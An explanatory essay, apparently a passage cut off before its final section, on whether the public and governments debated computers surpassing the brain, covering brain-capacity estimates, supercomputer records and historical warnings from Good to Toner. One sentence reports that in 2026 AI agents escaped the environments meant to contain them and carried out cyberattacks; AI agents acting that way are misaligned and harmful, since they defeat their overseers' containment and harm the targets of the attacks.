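# Whether the public and governments debate machines that exceed human computing capacity

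## What the question asks, and when computers passed estimates of the brain

For several decades a handful of researchers and small institutes have complained that computers are on course to exceed human capacity while the public and governments hardly discuss it. One was the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both parts of the complaint are vague, because "capacity" can mean speed or intelligence, and "discuss" can mean anything from a line in a trade magazine to an act of parliament.

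Strictly, computing capacity is the number of basic operations a machine can perform per second. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a form like scientific notation. According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, a person doing one sum every second would need more than 31,000 years to do what a computer running at 10¹² (a trillion) operations a second does in one second. The fastest supercomputer reached that speed in 1997.

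Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division but can do almost nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though people dispute the exact definition. Some require parity with an ordinary adult, others with a good professional in every desk job. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, is a process in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Each improvement has to make the next one possible, and the process stalls if every gain takes much more effort than the last.

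None of these definitions includes a number of operations per second. The link between speed and intelligence comes from a separate argument based on the brain.

### Estimates of the brain's capacity

Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so nobody can measure the brain's speed directly. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what the brain does.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based his estimate of the brain's computing capacity on the retina, the light-sensing tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists know fairly well what it computes. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000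 times as large as the retina, so by this method matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The estimate depends heavily on that last multiplication, and Moravec changed his mind about it. As he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his figure rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s. In the 1970s, he compared switching operations in brains and in circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s, he scaled up by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

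In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does and about 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. Much of the gap comes from the 1,000 calculations he allowed for each signal that crosses a connection.

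The most thorough of these attempts is more recent. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared four methods:

- Model the brain's mechanisms. Count the signals that cross synapses (the junctions between neurons) each second, and budget 1 to 100 operations for each. Carlsmith found totals of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.
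- Take a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, and scale up, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave this less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.
- Work from energy. Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information (Landauer's principle), so the brain's modest power supply puts a ceiling on how much it can compute.
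- Work from the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, which he discussed only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and he put the chance that this takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. A result from Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 work Carlsmith discusses, points well above his range. They needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and running that network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith did not treat this as strong evidence, since a smaller network might do as well. In any case, the computing needed to predict something does not measure what that thing can do.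 Needing a supercomputer to forecast a hurricane, for example, does not mean the hurricane can do a supercomputer's work.

The distinction between copying a brain and doing its work explains most of the spread in published estimates, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* puts at 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that copying a brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² with the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ with their chemistry. Estimates of the computing power needed only to do the brain's work are lower, and the headline figures of Moravec, Carlsmith and Kurzweil are within a factor of a hundred of one another.

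### The years in which computers passed the marks

TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed at solving a large system of linear equations, so its lists show when machines reached these numbers. The speeds below come from its *June 2005*, *June 2008*, *November 2011* and *June 2022* lists.

| Operations per second | First listed machine above the mark | List | Measured speed | Estimate at that level |
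|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L, United States | June 2005 | 1.368 × 10¹⁴ | Moravec |
| 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, United States | June 2008 | 1.026 × 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough |
| 10¹⁶ | K computer, Japan | November 2011 | 1.051 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, functional simulation |
| 10¹⁸ | Frontier, United States | June 2022 | 1.102 × 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons |

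By 2020 the Japanese machine Fugaku, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, had exceeded Carlsmith's entire plausible range. LineShine in Shenzhen led TOP500's June 2026 list at 2.198 × 10¹⁸, and TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten had not changed since. Carlsmith's outer figure of 10²¹ is about 450 times higher than LineShine's speed.

If the complaint is about raw speed, the fastest computer overtook the brain sometime between 2005 and 2011 on the three best-known estimates, but nobody can say exactly when, or whether the estimates are right. The machine dates are also less certain than they look, because owners decide whether to enter their computers in the TOP500 list. When Frontier took the record, insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China, by many accounts, already had two machines above 10¹⁸ operations per second, one of them for more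 than a year, and had submitted neither.

A computer's measured speed also depends on the test. Frontier reached 1.102 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test and, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), 6.86 × 10¹⁸ on another that allows less precise arithmetic. On a test that depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory, LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10¹⁶, which is a hundredth of its headline speed and just above Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

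Moravec and Kurzweil cared more about cheap computers than about record-breaking ones, because a technology changes society when many people can afford it. Moravec expected 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 by about 2030, and Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2023. By Carlsmith's figures, 10¹⁴ operations a second cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. Moravec's forecast therefore required the price to fall tenfold in ten years, which is quite possible. Kurzweil's required it to fall a thousandfold in three years, but his own rate of one doubling a year would have cut it only eightfold.

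### Why human-level AI did not follow

No AI with human abilities appeared in 2005, 2008 or 2011. One reason is that the owners of these machines wanted them for other work. BlueGene/L belonged to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which said at the time that the machine helped maintain the American nuclear stockpile without test explosions. Moravec complained in 2004 that several computers had already passed his 1980s estimate of the brain's computing capacity, but none was available for robotics.

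A computer that matched estimates of the brain's capacity would still have needed suitable software, and none existed. Moravec's own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed the equivalent of two Newtons and three Einsteins. Kurzweil acknowledged this weak point in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he said that many observers accepted his claims about hardware and that software was the controversial part. Even so, his date of 2045 for a radical break in human history appears to rest largely on extrapolated hardware, according to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

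Computing speed does not seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate it, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system.

Modern AI gets its software by training, in which a program adjusts itself over many examples, and training takes far more computation than use. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition system that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer with just enough capacity to *run* a human-level system could therefore have far too little to *create* one. Memory is another constraint. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he could not store the strengths of all its connections, some 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the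 anatomy at every step.

Computing capacity still matters. Carlsmith lists growth in available computing power as one of the key causes of recent progress, and training turns that power into software no one knew how to write. But passing an estimate of the brain's capacity did not trigger anything by itself. A complaint that society failed to notice in 2005 or 2011 would therefore be weak, and a stronger one would concern what machines can do.

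The leading AI systems of late 2026 are better than most people, and in some areas better than specialists, at programming and mathematics, and they can work for long stretches without supervision. That year, agents built by OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and carried out cyberattacks. Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his competitor Elon Musk both claimed in July that the "singularity", the point at which technological growth accelerates beyond human control, had arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its foothills. All three sell AI. No company has yet shown a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

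### Four levels of debate

Saying that society "debates" such machines can mean that someone mentions the subject, that people hold views on it, that they treat it as a priority, or that it affects decisions. A subject can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the next.

The press noted it as soon as supercomputers passed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* (2005) reported that BlueGene/L, which had doubled in size, ran nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. Its speed was 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the comparison fits Moravec's estimate. The same paragraph compared the machine's size to that of a big-screen television, and the article then moved on to IBM's share of the rankings without reporting anyone's opinion of the milestone.

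Genetically modified food in the United States passes more of the tests, but not all of them. Many Americans tell pollsters that they distrust it, but hardly any name it among the country's most important problems. Nuclear missiles in West Germany passed more still. In 1983 hundreds of thousands of people marched against new American missiles, and parliament voted to accept them anyway. A subject does not have to pass the tests in order. Without waiting for voters to take an interest, the US Department of Energy made a large public decision about computing capacity by running a development programme to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second.

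The claim that "there is no debate" can be true in one sense and false in another. Polls have found large majorities in the United States and Britain against developing superintelligence, so it is wrong to say in 2026 that the public has no view. It may still be right to say that the public does not vote on the issue. Much of the disagreement over the claim comes from this difference. Its defenders usually mean that the subject has not become a priority or changed a decision, while their critics respond by citing news coverage.

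People disagree even when they define the terms the same way. Some think society failed to debate the matter in time and left it to a few specialists until companies had built systems that were hard to control. Others think society neglected nothing important, because the public had little to decide while the machines were hypothetical, and more immediate problems deserved more attention. Still others think the current debate serves the AI industry, because talk of godlike machines advertises its products and distracts from the harm they do today.

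The first two views disagree about whether there was enough evidence to support a public debate before the systems existed, and whether such a debate would have changed any decision. The third disagrees with both about who set the terms of the discussion and who gains from it. Supporters of the third view can accept that people now talk about superintelligence a great deal and still consider that part of the problem.

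## The view that society failed to discuss it in time

The complaint is nearly as old as the idea of the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that such an explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He returned to the idea in a 1965 essay, often listed as Good (1966), and found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

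Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built and was surprised that so few people talked about it. He opens his essay by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early, a line reprinted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*. His one condition was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Later warnings

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for a while, because it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before the hardware matched the brain. As the event drew nearer, he thought, the idea would get more attention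 until it became commonplace.

Vinge is difficult to cite in support of this view, because he doubted that debate could stop the development of such machines. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and lived in fear of it, competition would drive the work on, and a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. The only possibility he left open was that people could influence the starting conditions.

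Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, criticised society as a whole for failing to discuss the dangers. He had assumed that sentient robots belonged to science fiction until 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue that they were a near-term possibility. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, called the public discussion of their dangers "clearly inadequate", and warned that the world was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Joy attributed the inadequate discussion to commercial incentives. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for sale and would not profit from publicising their dangers.

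Joy cited the atomic bomb as a precedent. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which he considered about 15 years too late. When he raised his worries, people who knew the field told him that these were not new and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day. Joy accepted that experts had written plenty, but he asked whether any of it had reached the public. He also did not think that knowing about a danger excused anyone from acting on it.

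The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that the book had a huge influence on elite opinion. Bostrom compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, and wrote that we would not be ready for superintelligence for a long time. He was more cautious than Vinge about whether superintelligence would come at all. In earlier work he had written that it would come if current trends continued and if it was technically feasible, and he considered both likely.

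By 2024, people who had worked with the companies were making the complaint too. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023 and helped found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told a Senate subcommittee that outsiders often treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while engineers at the leading companies were seriously pursuing it. Many of those involved thought it could be achieved within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare, but that preparation should start now even if the shortest estimates were wrong.

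She knew the companies well, but she offered no survey or count of what outsiders thought, so that half of her comparison rests on her own impression. Her audience is some evidence against it, because the subcommittee had been holding hearings on AI since 2023 and she praised its sustained focus. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AGI became central to how companies such as OpenAI sell themselves, but engineers can sincerely believe in a goal that is also good marketing.

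Senator Bernie Sanders argued that decisions about AI were undemocratic. At a Washington forum in September 2026, which he headlined with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, he said that the public had had "virtually no input" into AI, that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and that a handful of the richest people in the world had made nearly all the decisions, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Good had complained that hardly anyone mentioned the subject. By the time Sanders spoke, polls showed that Americans held strong views on it, and he objected that those views had had no effect on the decisions.

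### The argument and its weakest premise

Put together, the warnings make an argument with four premises:

1. The stakes are large. Machines that greatly exceed people would transform society and might escape human control.
2. Preparation takes years, so it has to begin before the machines exist.
3. The signs that such machines might be coming were public.
4. Institutions did not respond to them.

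If all four are true, society failed to discuss the matter in time.

Few people reject the first premise outright, because it only says what would follow if someone built the machines. Toner's testimony gives some support to the second. There is no agreed way to measure how close a system is to AGI or to compare the risks of two systems, there is no mature profession of independent AI auditors, and the government is short of technical staff. Nobody can fill these gaps in a month. She also pointed out that companies say it is too early to regulate because the science of safety is young, yet keep building more capable systems. The general problem, which scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects.

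The fourth premise depends on what counts as a response. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement by AI experts on the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres cited the experts' warnings in a speech and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. The speech was a response in a loose sense, but Sanders would probably not accept it as one.

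The view depends most on its third premise, which requires the signs to have been both published and good enough that a sensible minister or editor who read them should have acted. In 1965 the signs consisted of an argument and a forecast. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and this forecast was wrong.

By 1993 computer hardware was also improving steadily, but experts disagreed enormously about how far it was from matching the brain. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority believed the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while another suspected they might be short by a factor of ten billion.

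Joy's essay mixed good predictions with bad ones. He thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, tiny machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years. He feared that a swarm of self-copying machines could destroy the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo". By 2020 there were still no assemblers. If a parliament had taken the essay seriously, it might have spent much of its time on nanotechnology.

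In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, which gave governments much better evidence than the word of a novelist or one worried executive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) reports the results. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Of the researchers, 48% thought society should give research on reducing AI's risks more priority, and only 12% wanted less.

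Fisher and Severini would still object that surveys of AI researchers settle less than they seem to. They argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different assumptions about how technology changes over decades, and that knowing how current systems work does not show which assumptions are right. They place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who thinks the transformation is inevitable. But even a one-in-ten chance of so large a change within nine years would be reason enough to discuss it. The charge that society ignored the signs is therefore weak for 1965, arguable for 2000 and strong for the years after 2016.

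### Proposed causes of the lag

People have suggested at least seven reasons why institutions did not respond sooner. The evidence for most of these reasons is testimony from people close to the field, and measurements are rare.

Science fiction comes up in almost every account. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers felt the problem first, because they tried to imagine the far future in detail and found that they no longer could. Critch and Krueger suggest that research was held back because extinction by AI became a popular fictional trope and recent press reports used the same images, which put some academics off. An article in Time after Toner's hearing also complained that people had long relegated AGI to science fiction.

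But a film about killer robots also introduces millions of people to the idea. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, includes the claim that a century of robot-takeover stories has taught the public to expect a takeover, and that the public's fear comes from culture rather than from assessing the risk. Only two speakers in the material made that claim, and neither it nor the opposite claim comes with a measurement of the effect. Both could be true, since fiction may have made the subject familiar to cinema audiences and embarrassing to professors and officials.

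The field's record of failed predictions gave people a decent reason to discount new forecasts. Vinge himself conceded, citing the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. AI research has also gone through "AI winters", periods in which funding and interest fell away after a boom. That history nearly excuses the institutions, but a bad record should lower confidence in every predicted date, including the distant ones. Pessimists about AI progress have been wrong too. Critch and Krueger note that the winter some people had expected in the 2010s does not seem to have come.

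Another explanation is that the people who understand the technology work for private companies. Toner described an information gap between the top companies and the government, and she wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data, safety tests and accidents. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the series of Senate hearings in which Toner testified and found that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", which the senators were considering regulating.

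This fits the 2020s better than the decades before. Vinge taught at a state university, NASA published his paper, and anyone could buy the magazine with Joy's essay. The precedent Joy cited also counts against it, because the physicists who built the atomic bomb worked for the government and the public debate still came afterwards.

Seth Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that computer science has less of a tradition of policy work than biotechnology or nuclear engineering. He added that a libertarian outlook in the tech world favours less regulation, and that high salaries at AI companies keep experts out of government, which leaves governments with little capacity to make good AI policy. Critch and Krueger add that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. They quote a group of computing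 researchers who in 2018 compared this to doctors writing only about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects.

All this probably explains much of the general weakness of AI policy, but it is less convincing on superintelligence. Baum himself reported that many people in the AI community disliked the attention to superintelligence and considered it at best irrelevant. If more of them had gone to Washington in 2016, Congress might only have heard more experts say that there was nothing to worry about.

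Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to write reports on new technology for members of both parties. The Republican majority elected in 1994 cut off its funding, and the office closed in September 1995, two years after Vinge's paper and five before Joy's essay. Congress lost a source of advice that did not depend on companies, which Leach's hearings seem to have lacked. But the office had studied AI as one case in a 1985 report on information technology research, and no debate about machines smarter than people followed. Its closure also cannot explain any silence before 1995 or outside the United States. Comparing Congress with parliaments that kept such an office, as Britain's did, would better test whether the closure mattered.

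Short electoral horizons are an obvious possible explanation, although the evidence is thin. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that policymakers "may not plan far beyond current political administrations". Matheny also called extinction risks market failures, because a person who pays to reduce one gets no noticeable benefit in return. This explanation is plausible, but governments do undertake long projects when they consider them worthwhile. The American programme to build a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, for example, ran under three presidents. Elections also cannot explain why academics avoided the subject.

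The best experimental evidence concerns people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published experiments in which people extended exponentially growing series by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers.

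Supercomputer speeds show how large the error can become. The fastest machine went from 10¹² operations a second in 1997 to 10¹⁸ in 2022, doubling about every 15 months. At a steady pace, its speed would have grown 16-fold in the first five years. Someone who drew a straight line through those five years and extended it to 2022 would have predicted about 7.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, too low by a factor of about 13,000.

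Specialists also misjudge how computing will develop. Joy had helped design three microprocessor architectures, and until 1999 he thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, might end around 2010. He changed his mind because of progress in molecular electronics, which he expected to become enormously lucrative within the decade. It didn't, but ordinary silicon chips kept improving.

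Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments are hard to apply to technology because their series really were exponential, while real trends often stop. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration in 1904. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Individual technologies usually follow an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau. Kurzweil argues that new technologies keep starting new S-curves, so growth as a whole stays exponential, but this too is an assumption about the future. Even with a perfect forecast of computing speed, people could not have worked out from it when AI would learn to program.

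### Steven Mnuchin and the 50 to 100 years

In an interview on 24 March 2017, Mike Allen of the news site Axios asked Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury secretary, about AI taking over human jobs. Mnuchin replied that it was "not even on our radar screen", according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017). Scripps News reported that when Allen suggested it might be seven years away, Mnuchin said 50 or 100. The same day, the consultancy PwC published an estimate that 38% of American jobs could be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s.

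Summers (2017), himself a former Treasury secretary, compared the remark to climate change denial and creationism. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told GeekWire it was "utterly shocking".

The journalist Alan Murray defended Mnuchin in *CEO Daily* (Smith and Murray, 2017), writing that he had watched the video and thought the critics were unfair. Murray argued that Mnuchin had clearly used "artificial intelligence" to mean general, human-like intelligence, which many experts also believed was 50 years or more away. Axios reported that Mnuchin later told a House committee much the same. He said that by AI he had meant something like R2D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and that he was "fully aware" that technology was changing work.

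On that reading, Mnuchin's number was defensible. The combined forecast in Grace's survey was a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years, and the North American researchers expected them in 74 years, which is within his range. But the survey's forecast also included a 10% chance within nine years. A Treasury secretary who ignored a 10% chance of a banking collapse would be negligent, even if he was right that it probably would not happen. Even on Murray's reading, Mnuchin's answer did not fit the question, because Allen had asked about jobs and a machine can replace a worker without resembling R2D2.

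People who complain of neglect have also read too much into the remark. An undated UnHerd column says Mnuchin claimed there would be no impact at all for 50 or 100 years, and treats his remark as evidence that governments have "basically decided to ignore" the threat to jobs. One minister's answer in an interview cannot prove that governments in general have done so.

Science fiction is the cause that best fits this case. Mnuchin took his idea of AI from a film, so he did not count the machines already at work. Another cause, missing from the usual list, is the vagueness of the term "artificial intelligence". Toner told the Senate that disputes over definitions often derail policy conversations about AGI, and here Mnuchin and his critics used the term to mean different things.

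Private control of expertise explains very little. PwC had published its estimate, and President Obama's 2016 economic report had already discussed which jobs were easiest to automate, so the government had the information. The Office of Technology Assessment had advised Congress, not the Treasury. Computer science has little tradition of policy work, which may have played a part if Mnuchin had no one to brief him, but there is no record of whether he had anyone. There is also no sign that he extrapolated a trend incorrectly or was thinking of earlier AI winters.

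Politicians' focus on the next election does not explain the lack of debate well either, because jobs matter to voters at every election. The new administration talked about jobs constantly, but preferred to blame trade for their loss. Murray, who otherwise defended Mnuchin, criticised President Trump for focusing so much on trade as a disruptive force and so little on technology.

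## The view that nothing important was neglected

Alan Turing had talked about machines smarter than people on national radio before his wartime colleague I. J. Good remarked in 1965 that people outside science fiction seldom mentioned them. People who deny that anything important was neglected can cite many such examples. They argue that the public and governments discussed intelligent machines from the beginning, mostly as "automation". They also argue that anything left out could wait, because nobody knew how to build a superintelligent machine, so there was nothing useful to decide about one. The two arguments need separate answers, because waiting could have been reasonable even if the early discussions were superficial.

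### Turing on the radio

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme, Turing (1951) noted that a computer can imitate any other calculating machine. So if the brain is a kind of machine, he argued, a computer with the right program could behave like a brain. He thought this would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and he admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

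Near the end of his 1951 radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?", Alan Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He thought that even if they kept it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

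Few people heard Turing's talk, one of five by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) puts the audience for one Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000, when popular programmes on the other services drew a few million. Jones found repeated assurances in the series that the work would not lead to "electronic brains". He could find only one review of Turing's talk. The reviewer disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but said it did not frighten him and seemed to him a misuse of words. Jones also counted 24 BBC broadcasts on computers and related subjects between 1946 and 1956, so the general topic was hardly taboo.

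Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave at about the same time on a discussion programme for the BBC's more popular Home Service. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Even this early, stark warning was partly about employment. Bernardo Gonçalves, who studies Turing's thought, points out that Turing was speaking there about intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs.

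### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He raised his worries in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which became an article in its journal. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that many people "pooh-poohed" the dangers because they assumed that a machine could produce only what people had put into it. As a counterexample, he cited a checkers program developed at IBM that adjusted its strategy by examining the games it had played. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

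Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, if it worked so much faster that its owners might understand what it was doing only after the damage was done. Someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum output, for example, may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to win on points might do so even if that destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He worried mainly about machines too fast for people to correct and goals that people had specified badly, though he also wrote that machines came closer to dominating people as they grew more capable.

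Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man who lost to the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

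Samuel's argument that machines have no will is a good answer to someone who thinks computers have minds of their own, but it misses Wiener's point. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it. Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he later called one of Wiener's earlier papers level-headed by contrast with some of the later ones.

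In its 1964 interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the general news magazine U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener more than thirty questions. Only two were directly about lost jobs, while at least five were about whether machines would get the upper hand, become smarter than people, learn more than people, take over the earth or declare war. Wiener said there was a danger if people grew too lazy or cowardly to make their own decisions, but that machines would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever.

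The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether to halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano answered that nobody could stop it, just as nobody could stop a river from reaching the sea, but that people could build dams to control the flow.

### Automation and jobs

When governments took up the subject, they mostly discussed work. In October 1955 a subcommittee of the US Congress held hearings on automation, where union leaders, executives and engineers argued mainly about whether machines would put people out of work and how to help those who lost their jobs. The issue was pressing because computer use was growing quickly. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

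In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. They warned that computers combined with automatic machinery could produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers, and they proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. That August, Congress created a national commission on technology, automation and economic progress. Its members reported in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. They recommended public jobs for people who could not find others and a minimum income for families.

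The automation debate therefore went much further than anything Turing or Wiener started. It had organised interests on both sides, and it led to a law and a commission. But the commission reached its reassuring conclusion by assuming that employers would always want people for something. That assumption is reasonable for machines that weld car bodies or keep accounts, but it may fail for machines that do everything better and more cheaply. The commission could not have decided what to do about such machines, because its conclusion depended on there being none.

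At least one writer at the time kept the two subjects apart. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in the business magazine Fortune, Burck (1964) described mass unemployment as the fear that worried "the columnists and commentators", and dismissed the group behind *The Triple Revolution* as offbeat. He discussed two separate questions: whether computers would become intelligent enough to push people into a humiliating role, and whether people would hand their moral decisions over to computers.

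Other critics wrote about people becoming servants of machines, but many of them did not mean intelligent computers. Hong describes the historian Lewis Mumford's warning about a "megamachine" that had escaped human control, by which Mumford meant a whole system of technology and bureaucracy. The threat was more literal in films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American defence computer becomes intelligent and enslaves humanity. Hong concludes that a Frankenstein-like fear of thinking machines was widespread in the 1960s, but his evidence is mostly a comic poem and films such as this one.

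Britain came closer to an official judgement on general machine intelligence. The Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and his scathing report was published in 1973. He argued that programs that did well on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. The BBC then televised a debate in which three researchers disputed Lighthill's view that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. British funding for AI shrank afterwards. The prospect of human-like machines did affect a decision here, but the question was whether such machines were possible and deserved money. Lighthill had persuaded the funders not to expect them, so nobody needed to decide how to control them.

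The record supports a modest version of the first argument. In every decade from the 1950s on, people raised the possibility that machines would exceed them, sometimes in front of a large audience, and governments seriously debated one consequence of automation. But Good wrote that people "seldom" raised the possibility, and a handful of talks and articles does not refute him. A debate in 1964 also could not settle what to do about systems that companies began to build half a century later.

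### The case for waiting

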